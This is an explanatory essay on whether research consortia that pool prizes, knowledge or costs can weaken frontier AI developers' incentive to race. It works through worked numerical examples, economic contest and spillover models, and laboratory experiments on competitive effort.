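# Can shared-benefit research consortia reduce the incentive to race toward frontier AI?

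## What is a shared-benefit research consortium, and what race is it meant to slow?

A research consortium is a group of independent organisations, often rivals, that fund or run research together. Economists usually call this a research joint venture. In a shared-benefit research consortium, the members also agree, before anyone knows who will succeed, to divide the gains from success. Companies and states are competing to be first to build the most capable AI systems, and many people inside those companies think the competition has made the work too fast to be safe. Competitors might have less reason to hurry if each knew it would receive part of the gains whoever won.

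On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the co-founder of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would back a pause if all his competitors paused too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

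### The race and its prize

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that builds them. As the best systems improve, a developer that doesn't improve its own can stop being a frontier developer.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a technological race as a competition to develop a technology in which the largest reward goes to whoever gets there first. The paper also uses the phrase "winner takes more", which, unlike "winner-take-all", allows for a smaller reward for second place. The extra gain from leading or arriving first can come from patents or secrecy, from customers who find it hard to switch, or from an early claim on scarce hardware, data and staff. For a state, it may be a military lead, which is harder to divide than money.

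The incentive to race depends less on the size of the prize than on the gap between what the winner gets and what a loser gets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points to Anthropic's talk of a $30 trillion total addressable market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. If three frontier developers split that market equally, the gap would be zero, but if customers flocked to the first and stayed there, it would be enormous. Askell and her co-authors expect cooperation to be harder when winning is worth much more than losing, because a developer then has more to lose by holding back while others hurry and more to gain by hurrying while others hold back.

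Nobody knows how much more the first developer to reach frontier AI would gain than those who follow. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the front-runner's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want. They add that the race may be a permanent effort to stay ahead, with no finishing line. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly cautions that winner-take-all assumptions fail if several developers arrive close together, or if espionage and independent discovery spread the technology. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an intermediate case. In his calibration, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals takes the prize with probability 55 percent, against one third when all three are level. He set how strongly a lead affects the odds so that his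 model would reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the 55 percent illustrates the mechanism and is not an empirical estimate. If being first brought little extra reward, a consortium would have little to share and there would not be much of a race to slow.

The prize is also only one reason developers go too fast. Each developer bears only part of the danger its own speed creates and ignores the part that falls on others. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and sharing the prize does not remove it.

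### Pooling costs, knowledge or gains

Consortium members can pool what they spend, what they learn or what they earn, and these have very different effects on the race. Suppose three frontier developers, A, B and C, compete for a prize of 90, and the losers get nothing. If all three move at the same pace, each has a one in three chance of winning and expects 30. A developer can speed up by spending 10 on extra chips and staff. If only A does so, its chance rises to one half, while B and C drop to one quarter each. A then expects 45 minus 10, or 35, so it gains 5 by speeding up.

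B can anticipate this. It expects 22.5 if it keeps its old pace and 26 if it speeds up too, and C reasons the same way. Once all three have sped up, each again has one chance in three but is 10 poorer, so it expects 20 instead of 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by hurrying whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone hurries than if nobody did. Axios applied the term to frontier developers in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

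Suppose each developer also runs its own testing laboratory at a cost of 6, and the three replace these with one joint laboratory and pay 2 each. The saving is a sensible reason to form a research consortium, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to race. Every developer is 4 better off whether it wins or loses, so the winner still gets 90 more than a loser, and A still gains 5 by speeding up alone.

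Pooling knowledge reduces how much a developer can improve its odds of winning by spending more. In Gan's extreme case, every developer publishes all its findings about capabilities at once. A's extra effort then moves B and C forward as far as it moves A, so each developer's chance stays at one in three and A gains nothing from the 10 it spent. One developer still collects the 90, but speed no longer decides which. Real sharing is only partial, so rivals keep racing over the findings they don't share. Gan notes that delaying publication gives the publisher a head start during the delay, that developers keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever the others publish. Askell and colleagues observed in 2019 that explicit research collaboration in AI was fairly limited, partly because companies find it hard to separate results, data and code from their product plans.

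Pooling gains narrows the gap between what the winner and the losers receive. If A, B and C agree to split the 90 equally, each receives 30 whoever wins. A could still spend 10 to improve its odds of winning, but its expected payoff would fall to 20. The pooled share, written *s*, is the fraction of the prize that all members split equally whoever wins. It runs from 0, where the winner keeps everything, to 1, where the whole prize is split. With *s* at one third, 30 goes into the pot and each member gets 10 back. The winner ends up with 70 and the losers with 10 each, which narrows the gap from 90 to 60. At that share, if A alone speeds up, its expected gain equals the 10 it spends.

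Equal splitting looks attractive here because the three developers start from equal positions. A developer that put its own chance of winning at 60 percent would expect 54 from the race but only 30 from the split. *The Tragedy of Productivity* similarly argues that an actor who believes it will win may rationally prefer the race to a cooperative outcome that limits or shares its advantage.

### Sharing with rivals and sharing with the public

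"Shared benefit" can also mean benefit to the public, and a consortium can provide one kind of benefit without the other. Askell and colleagues say in a footnote that agreements to distribute the economic gains from winning could make the collective problem less severe. Whether they do depends on who pays and when.

Suppose A, B and C each promise 10 to a public fund, whoever wins. The public gains 30, but the incentive to race is unchanged because winners and losers pay the same amount. A promise to hand over only profits above 100 would also change nothing, since the prize never reaches 100. If instead only the winner must give up 30, the gap between winning and losing falls from 90 to 60, as it does when the three pool 30 among themselves. But the money then leaves the group, so each developer expects 20 from the contest at normal pace instead of the 30 it would expect under pooling, and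 losers still get nothing. Developers therefore have less reason to sign, and one that is falling behind has no share of the prize to compensate it for staying slow.

The table compares these arrangements. The winner's and losers' figures include the cost of testing laboratories, which is 6 each unless the three share one.

| Arrangement | Winner ends with | Each loser ends with | Gap between winning and losing | Net gain to one developer from speeding up alone |
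|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 84 | −6 | 90 | 5 |
| Shared laboratory bill | 88 | −2 | 90 | 5 |
| All findings published at once | 84 | −6 | 90 | −10 |
| One third of the prize pooled | 64 | 4 | 60 | 0 |
| Whole prize pooled | 24 | 24 | 0 | −10 |
| Each developer gives the public 10 | 74 | −16 | 90 | 5 |
| Winner alone gives the public 30 | 54 | −6 | 60 | 0 |

### Where consortia stop and how they fail

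Most research consortia do pre-competitive research, meaning work on tools, data or methods that rivals share before they compete on products. Askell and colleagues' suggestions for AI are largely of this kind: common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research, and joint work on proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended.

Once members pool something valuable, they have new ways to cheat. A member free-rides when it takes a share of the gains but contributes less than its part, for instance by sending its weakest staff to the joint laboratory. It defects when it breaks the agreement, either by racing in secret or by leaving to race alone. In the example, a developer that left the equal split and sped up while the other two kept their pace would expect 35 instead of 30, so the split lasts only if members cannot easily leave. A member that races in secret gains less, because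 it must still divide the prize if it wins, unless it can also hide the winnings.

An outsider is a developer that competes for the same prize without joining the consortium. A cartel is a group of rivals who agree to restrain competition among themselves in price, output or innovation. A consortium that succeeds in reducing frontier developers' incentive to race could fit this definition, because it deliberately reduces competition in innovation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

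### Two tests

Many joint projects between rivals are called consortia, and most do some good. Two questions help determine whether one could also slow a race.

The gap test is whether the arrangement shrinks the gap between winning and losing. Cooperation between rivals can leave that gap unchanged, though it is often mistaken for a step away from racing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body in September 2026, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Such a body might well make all three more careful, but unless its rules also limited speed or redistributed money among them, the reward for arriving first would stay the same. Complete and immediate sharing of knowledge is the exception to the test, because it can remove the advantage of speed even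 if the gap stays wide. For a consortium that pools research, one must therefore also ask whether any member can still get ahead.

The coverage test is whether the arrangement included everyone who could win. A consortium of A, B and C would fail it if the example had a fourth developer, D, outside the consortium. A, B and C split the whole prize whenever one of them wins it, so they have stopped racing each other. With all four at normal pace, D has one chance in four. If D speeds up, its chance rises to two in five. That is worth 13.5 to D and costs 10, so D speeds up. The members' combined chance then falls from three quarters to three fifths, and each of them expects 18 instead of 22.5.

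Amodei makes this argument about China. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead the projects of authoritarian states, because any further slowing would let those projects pull ahead. On this reasoning, an arrangement may leave out a developer who is far enough behind, but only for a while. The list of developers who could win has to be updated as the gaps between them change, and in the summer of 2026 Axios was already describing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as catching up.

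## How much does sharing the prize weaken the incentive to race?

In the example of A, B and C, each developer could only choose whether or not to spend 10 on extra speed. Real frontier developers can spend any amount, so we need to know how much they would choose to spend. Economists usually begin with a contest in which a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If A, B and C each spend 20, each has one chance in three. If A alone doubles its spending to 40, its chance rises to one in two.

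Suppose all three spend the same amount, x, and A considers spending 1 more. Its chance of winning rises by about 2/(9x), and with a prize of 90 that improvement is worth 20/x. A therefore gains by spending more as long as x is below 20 and loses by it once x is above 20. B and C face the same sum, so all three stop at 20. Now let them pool a share *s* of the prize. Only the rest still depends on who wins, so each stops at 20 × (1 − *s*). With N rivals, each spends

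((N − 1) / N²) × (1 − *s*) × the prize.

If the three developers pool nothing, each spends 20 on speed for an expected 30 and nets 10. If they pool half, each spends 10 and nets 20. If they pool everything, each spends nothing on speed and keeps the full 30. The incentive to race falls in proportion to the share pooled. Pooling a third was enough to make speeding up pointless when developers could spend only 10 or nothing, but here it lowers each developer's spending only from 20 to about 13.

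In this contest, spending affects only who wins. A real developer's spending also brings the technology into existence, so if three developers pooled the whole prize, each would pay all of its own costs and collect a third of the gains, which invites free-riding. The natural remedy is to pay members according to what they put in, but this brings the race back, because sharing weakens the incentive to race only when members' shares don't depend on performance. If A, B and C divide the 90 in proportion to what each spent, A receives 90 times its share of the total spending, minus its own spending, which is what it expected from the original contest. All three therefore go back to spending 20, and the only difference is that each gets a certain payment instead of a chance at the whole prize.

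### From wasted money to danger

The only cost of racing discussed so far is wasted money. The idea that a narrower gap between winning and losing could also make AI safer goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It was a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In its model, each developer has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of care from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A developer's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

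In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the enmity between developers. If e is 0, a developer doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no developer knows how capable anyone is, each takes care equal to μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of developers and e is the enmity between them. At that level, the gain from cutting care slightly equals the loss. Cutting care by 0.01 raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning is better than watching a rival win by e times the winner's care. But the developer would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster one percentage point more likely. With three developers, μ at 1 and full enmity, each takes care of one third, so the chance of disaster is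 67 percent. Halving the enmity lowers that to 33 percent, and at an enmity of one third or less, everyone takes complete care.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Splitting the prize also lowers enmity, but less than proportionally. If three developers start at full enmity, because losers get nothing, and then pool half the prize, the winner ends up with two thirds of it and each loser with one sixth. A loser now gets a quarter of what the winner gets, so enmity falls only from 1 to 0.75 and the chance of disaster to 56 percent. They would have to pool three quarters of the prize to halve enmity. The effect is weaker than in the spending contest because pooling also reduces what the winner would lose in a disaster, which weakens the winner's reason to take care.

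Enmity can also have causes other than money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies' promises to give away very large profits. The reasons it lists for preferring a rival's victory to a disaster are economic, such as a weak first-mover advantage. No division of profits would do much to reduce the enmity of a government that fears what a hostile state would do with the technology.

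Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the race is more dangerous when every developer knows every other's capability, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. With three developers and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 75 percent at full enmity and 53 percent at half, instead of 67 and 33 percent. A consortium would have trouble avoiding this problem. If it inspects its members to divide the prize fairly, and lets them all see how close together they are, it could lose much of the safety gained by sharing.

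### How much delay a shared prize would buy

Gan's model puts numbers on a similar trade-off. It covers what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide what fraction of their computing power to put into capability research. When they race, each puts in half, the period lasts 18 months, and the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out the value of all three is 75 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slowing down lowers the risk because it allows more safety research before each new level of capability.

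A racing developer would accept a month of delay only if the delay removed enough danger to make up for what the developer lost by waiting. Suppose again that the prize is worth 90. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the total value at stake, so each of the three developers also has a business worth 30 that it keeps whoever wins. A developer level with its two rivals therefore expects 60, half from its business and half from its one-in-three chance at the prize. If it arrives a month after them, its chance of winning drops from 33.3 percent to about 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected value by 1.5. Waiting a month for its money lowers it by another 0.15, at Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. The total loss is 1.65, or 2.75 percent of the 60, and the reduction in danger would have to be worth at least that much to the developer.

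The delay is worth it, then, only if it cuts the danger by at least 2.75 percent. But the developer's own research creates just a third of the danger, so its delay removes a third of what would disappear if all three waited. It will hold back only where a month's delay by everyone would remove three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. (Gan measures danger as hazard accumulated over the period. A cut of 8.3 percent would raise a 25 percent chance of getting through to about 27 percent.)

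He writes this hurdle as Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value. Of the 8.3 percent, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience. Another 0.50 comes from the hazard externality, since two thirds of the harm from each developer's speed falls on its rivals and the developer ignores it. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, everybody slows together, so nobody falls behind, and the industry counts all the danger. The developers would therefore accept any month of delay that removed more than 0.25 percent of the danger.

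Gan's model has no pool, but adding one changes only one term. Each developer receives an equal part of the pool whoever wins, so that money counts toward the value of its business. The total stays the same, but the part that depends on winning shrinks from π to (1 − *s*)π. If the three developers pool half the prize, the contest part of the hurdle falls from 7.5 to 3.75 and the whole hurdle falls to 4.5. This is the same game as Gan's case with π at 0.25 instead of 0.50. Pooling the whole prize reproduces his case in which speed has no effect on who wins. The table also includes a pool of 73 percent because its hurdle of 2.75 matches another case he solved.

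| Arrangement among three developers | Hurdle for a month of delay | Computing power put into capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pooled | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half the prize pooled | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 73 percent of the prize pooled | 2.75% | 3% | 37 months | 33% |
| Whole prize pooled | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
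| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Pooling half the prize adds about eleven months and lowers the risk by 26 percentage points. Pooling the other half adds more than two further years and lowers the risk by another 37 points, so the second half brings most of the benefit. Gan also finds that the best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 percent risk, almost the same as pooling half the prize. Forcing every developer to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the risk to 54 percent. That is a smaller reduction than pooling half the prize achieves, because developers race harder once the danger is smaller and put all the rest of their computing power into capability research.

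### The danger that falls on others

Pooling the whole prize leaves a 12 percent risk, twice the 6 percent left by a common rule. The extra 6 percentage points come from the hazard externality, which makes each developer stop slowing down too soon even when it gains nothing by winning. This difference is small in this calibration compared with the 63 points that pooling removes, but the result depends on which problem the developers, or their governments, solve first.

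If liability law first made each developer bear the full danger of its own research, the risk from racing would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Pooling the whole prize would then cut it to 6 percent, a drop of 27 points instead of the 63 points when pooling comes first. The order matters because the two problems make each other worse. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a small gain to justify hurrying. Averaging the two orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule to the contest for the prize.

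These figures also assume an extremely dangerous technology. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk at racing speed, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The hurdle for a month of delay is then only 1.7 percent, and the contest accounts for less than one percentage point of that. Pooling the whole prize would reduce the risk from 25 percent to about 10 percent, and a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the difference, so the hazard externality becomes the larger problem.

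If the risk of catastrophe is about 12 percent or less, sharing the prize doesn't weaken the incentive to race. Impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make developers put half of their computing power into research, even without a contest for the prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but they don't cover a full-speed race, which is presumably more dangerous than the average future. Gan therefore treats 25 percent as a cautious lower case. Still, the case for sharing the prize is strongest for people who think the race is very likely to end in catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten has more reason to want liability or a common rule.

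Gan fitted κ to an assumed racing speed, so he attributed to the contest all the speed that impatience and the hazard externality could not explain. If real developers hurry for other reasons, for example because each believes that its own AI would be safer than its rivals', the contest explains less of their speed and pooling would slow them less. Gan also had to guess that the prize makes up half of the value at stake, but this guess does not affect the hurdle after pooling, because the racing speed fixes only the product of κ and π. With a smaller prize he would have needed a larger κ, and pooling half of the prize would still have lowered the hurdle to 4.5.

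The length of the takeoff period hardly changes what full pooling achieves. If the danger at full speed is 75 percent, full pooling leaves a risk of 10 to 16 percent for takeoff periods of 9 to 36 months. However, the model leaves out much of what developers do. Its developers choose a research effort once and never react to a rival's lead, earn nothing from customers along the way, and cannot choose to do more safety research.

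### Fewer rivals or a smaller prize

Developers could also weaken the race by merging. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers who divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more developers, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

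They also find that each developer expects to gain from somebody reaching the goal only when the number of developers is below a critical level. Above that level, each expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explains why in a 2026 article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would harm a developer just as much if it dropped out, so it may as well race and hope to win. Pooling the prize weakens this incentive, because a developer that would collect the same amount whoever won has little reason to join a race that it expects to leave it worse off.

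Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers make everyone better off under some conditions. Giving each developer more resources always speeds up AI's arrival, but it also makes the outcome safer when there are few enough developers. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Gan's numbers give a rough estimate of how much sharing would have the same effect as a merger. Going from three developers to two, with the prize and each developer's business unchanged, lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to 5.0 percent and the risk from 75 to 53 percent. Three developers would get the same result by pooling about 43 percent of the prize. Adding a fourth developer raises the hurdle to 10.6 percent, and the four would have to pool a quarter of the prize to return to the speed of three that pooled nothing.

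Other models give different answers on whether two rivals are safer than four. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets each developer choose how few restrictions to put on its AI. Fewer restrictions make the AI stronger in competition, and the least restricted AI determines whether there is a catastrophe. Two rivals are the worst case unless the prize is large, because one small step is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. This effect follows the fraction (N − 1)/N² from the simple contest, which is 1/4 with two rivals, 2/9 with three and 3/16 with four. But total spending in that contest rises with each new rival. If the prize is 90, it goes from 45 with two to 60 with three and 67.5 with four. Whether merging four developers into two is safer can therefore depend on whether the danger comes from the most reckless developer or from everyone's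 combined speed. In Gan's model, if each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, each one's incentive to race is strongest with three rivals and weaker beyond that, but total risk still rises with every added developer, up to the five he tried.

A single developer is safer than competing developers in both Polborn's and Gan's models. A group that includes every rival and pools the whole prize removes the contest just as a merger would. Pooling also avoids the problem that arises with an intermediate number of rivals in Polborn's model, because it lowers the reward for recklessness however many rivals there are.

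Polborn's results suggest that pooling part of the prize may not prevent a race if a small technical advantage nearly always decides the winner. In his model, every developer then drops all restrictions, even when each values victory far less than it fears catastrophe. Pooling a share *s* of the prize would multiply the gain from loosening restrictions by 1 − *s* and leave the expected loss from a catastrophe unchanged. If technical strength mattered ten times as much as it takes to make every developer drop all restrictions, they would have to pool at least nine tenths of the prize before any of them had a reason to hold back.

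The other difficulty is that everyone's restraint depends on the developer that values winning most. The others match its recklessness, because falling behind would lose them their chance of winning without making anyone safer. A pool therefore has to share whatever that developer wants to win. A company that wants revenue might accept a third of it. But if the developer wants to control the technology, or is a state that wants a military lead, the pool could share all the profit without slowing the race.

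### How people race in experiments

These models assume that people work out what a contest is worth and spend accordingly. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had 144 Purdue University students compete in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency exchangeable for dollars. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100, at a cost that grew with the square of the effort. Their performance was that effort multiplied by a random number. Everyone played 20 rounds of each of three kinds of contest, with a new opponent every round. In the first, the better performer took the whole prize. In the second, a lottery awarded the whole prize, with odds in proportion to performance. In the third, the two players divided the prize in proportion to performance. Luck had a small effect on performance for half of the students and a large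 effect for the other half.

| Contest | Predicted effort, little luck | Average effort, little luck | Predicted effort, much luck | Average effort, much luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer takes all | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Lottery for the whole prize | 34.6 | 51.3 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| Prize divided by performance | 34.6 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 42.4 |

Sharing reduced effort even where theory predicted it would make no difference. The lottery and the divided prize should have drawn the same effort, because a contestant's expected gain from spending is the same whether spending determines their share of the prize or their chance of winning all of it. But the students put in 8 to 12 percent less effort when they divided the prize than in the lottery, and 17 to 28 percent less than when the better performer took everything. They also ended up with more money, more evenly spread, when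 they divided the prize than in either of the other contests.

The students nevertheless tried about a third harder than theory predicted when they divided the prize. Cason and colleagues found one reason when they had the students compete for a prize of zero. Almost 60 percent paid something to win it, and the 15 who tried hardest also put in more effort than the others in every contest for money. People value winning as well as the prize, and an agreement to share the prize doesn't remove that motive.

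None of these contests split the prize equally regardless of who won, so they test a weaker kind of sharing than the pool that A, B and C could form. The experiments in the dissertation *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests* come a little closer. A single large prize drew the most effort, and several equal prizes drew less effort than several unequal ones. This fits the idea that effort increases with the gap between winning and losing.

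Dividing a prize by performance can also attract more competitors. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment in which people chose whether to enter a contest. More people entered when the prize was divided by performance than when the winner took it all, and together they achieved more, because stronger contestants discouraged weaker ones less. A consortium that paid frontier developers by their results might therefore keep laggards in a race they were about to quit.

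The experiment closest to the race in AI did not vary how the prize was shared. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward a step and a half and earned it more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won 100 points. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose all its earnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

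Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, but they found no difference between the groups that faced maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had made one in the round before. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, and being ahead to discourage it, though these effects were statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

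If people take risks because they fear falling behind, pooling the prize should reduce that fear, since they would lose less by falling behind. But the experiment cannot show whether people who expected to share the prize would have raced less, because the leading company in every group took all 100 points, which were split only in an exact tie.

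## Does pooling the research itself slow development or speed it up?

In most research consortia, members share findings or plan research together, but each sells its own products and keeps what it earns. Whether this makes research faster or slower depends largely on spillovers, the benefits rivals get from a developer's research without paying for it. A company that expects rivals to copy half of what it learns has less reason to pay for research, and the rivals have less need to do their own. A consortium can replace this copying with deliberate sharing. It can also let its members decide together how much research to do, a separate choice that sometimes has the opposite effect on speed.

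### Two companies and a leak

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents a widely used model in which two companies sell the same product and do research to make it cheaper to produce. If one company does an amount of research x, its cost per unit falls by x and its rival's falls by βx. The spillover β ranges from 0, where the rival gains nothing, to 1, where it gains as much as the company that did the research. Research gets harder as it goes on, so an amount x costs γx²/2, where γ is a constant, and twice as much research costs four times as much. The companies first decide how much research to do and then how much to produce.

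Working backwards from the production decision, company 1 produces

(a − A + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂) / 3b,

where a is the price the product would fetch if almost none were on sale, b is how much the price falls with each unit sold, and A is the unit cost before any research. The term (2β − 1)x₂ is the effect of company 2's research on company 1. Cheaper production lets company 2 sell more, which pushes down the price and costs company 1 sales, but the leak also makes company 1's own production cheaper. At β = 1/2 the two effects cancel. If less than half leaks, each company is worse off when the other does research, and if more than half leaks, each is better off.

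If each company chooses its research alone, each does

(a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

If they choose research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

(a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

The only change is that 1 + β replaces one factor of 2 − β, and it is larger only if β exceeds 1/2. Companies that plan their research together consider how it affects each other, so they do less of it when it hurts the partner and more when it helps.

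Suppose the price starts at 30 and falls by 1 with each unit sold, and each unit costs 20 to make. Suppose also that γ is 2, so research worth x costs x². Without any research, each company would earn 11.1.

| Arrangement | Each company's own research | Total fall in its unit cost | Each company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen separately, nothing shared | 2.86 | 2.86 | 10.2 |
| Chosen separately, everything shared | 1.43 | 2.86 | 16.3 |
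| Chosen jointly, nothing shared | 1.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Chosen jointly, everything shared | 4.00 | 8.00 | 20.0 |

Companies that choose separately and share nothing end up with 10.2 each, less than if neither had done any research. Burr, Knauff and Stepanova (2013) show in *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers* that two companies always end up worse off this way when no research leaks between them. Customers benefit because the product gets cheaper.

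Joint choice without sharing is the only arrangement in the table that slows research. It cuts progress by more than half and raises both companies' profits. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin restated this half of their result in a 1990 erratum because an inequality had been printed the wrong way round. Such an agreement doesn't always slow the leader, though. The model assumes that both companies do the same amount of research, but in this example they would earn just as much together if one did 2.5 and the other did none. The company still doing research would then progress almost as fast as in the race.

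If two companies share all their results but don't plan their research together, progress stays at 2.86. Each company halves its own research because it can free-ride on the other's, and the other's results exactly replace what it cut. If they also plan together, progress is nearly three times as fast as in the race. This is the fastest of the four arrangements and also the most profitable, so two companies free to design their own consortium would choose it.

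The two companies would move faster still if they also shared the gains by setting production together, as a single seller would. Each would then cut its unit cost by 10. Sharing the gains slowed A, B and C because their prize was 90 however much they spent, and speed only decided who got it. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, research creates the gains, so a company that keeps more of them does more research. The race toward frontier AI is partly a contest for a fixed prize and partly research that creates new gains.

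Economists usually recommend joint choice with full sharing because they want more innovation than companies provide on their own. Even the race in the table produces too little innovation for society as a whole in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's analysis, which counts lower prices and higher profits as benefits but leaves out danger. Anyone who thinks frontier AI is moving too fast would want the arrangement that economists like least. That arrangement is effectively a cartel in innovation, and Burr and colleagues suggest that competition authorities should be less tolerant of joint research where spillovers are small.

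### Adding up results or adding up money

The saving jumps to 8 because d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model adds the companies' results together, which assumes that their work never overlaps. Two companies that each find a saving of 4 and share it both save 8, and each does only the cheap early part of its own research. Together they spend 32, while a single laboratory with that budget would find a saving of only 5.7. *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D* (Amir, Jin and Troege) proposes that a given budget should always achieve more in one laboratory than in two whose results leak to each other. Models that add up results generally fail this test when returns diminish. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (Amir, 2000) describes d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model as questionable for large spillovers, which the saving of 8 requires.

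In a 1992 model by Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang, which Burr and colleagues restate, a company's saving depends instead on its own research spending plus β times its rival's. The two arrangements without sharing still give savings of 2.86 and 1.25, because nothing is combined. But companies that share everything and choose their spending separately save only 1.25, compared with 2.86 in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. The rival's spending has already paid for the easy findings, so a company saves little by spending more, and its rival benefits just as much.

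In this version, companies that plan their research together and share all of it save 2.86, which makes them as fast as racing companies at half the spending. The two are equally fast only if no research leaks during the race. If a quarter of each company's spending also benefits its rival, racing companies save 2.41 and the consortium is faster. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, summarize the earlier finding that when companies both share all their research and plan it together, they have lower prices and higher profits than companies that do only one of these or neither.

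A consortium that shares findings but lets each member set its own budget could therefore slow research or leave it unchanged, depending on how much the members' work overlaps. If three frontier developers are all trying the same few ideas, adding up their spending is the better way to model their combined research. In both models, setting budgets jointly slows research when members keep their findings to themselves, and full sharing reverses much or all of that slowdown.

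Burr and colleagues also calculate how much companies gain from choosing research jointly if doing so doesn't change how much leaks. The gain is greatest when nothing leaks, falls to zero at β = 1/2 and then rises again. In the example, each company gains 2.3 with no spillover and 1.0 with complete spillover. Developers that can keep their secrets would therefore profit most from an agreement to go slower.

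### Why Gan's developers slow down when they publish

Neither model includes danger from the technology. Gan includes it, and finds that complete sharing without a joint decision slows frontier developers as much as a common rule would. Publishing every capability finding immediately removes the contest for the prize, as it did for A, B and C. All three developers then work from one shared frontier, which advances with the average amount of research they do.

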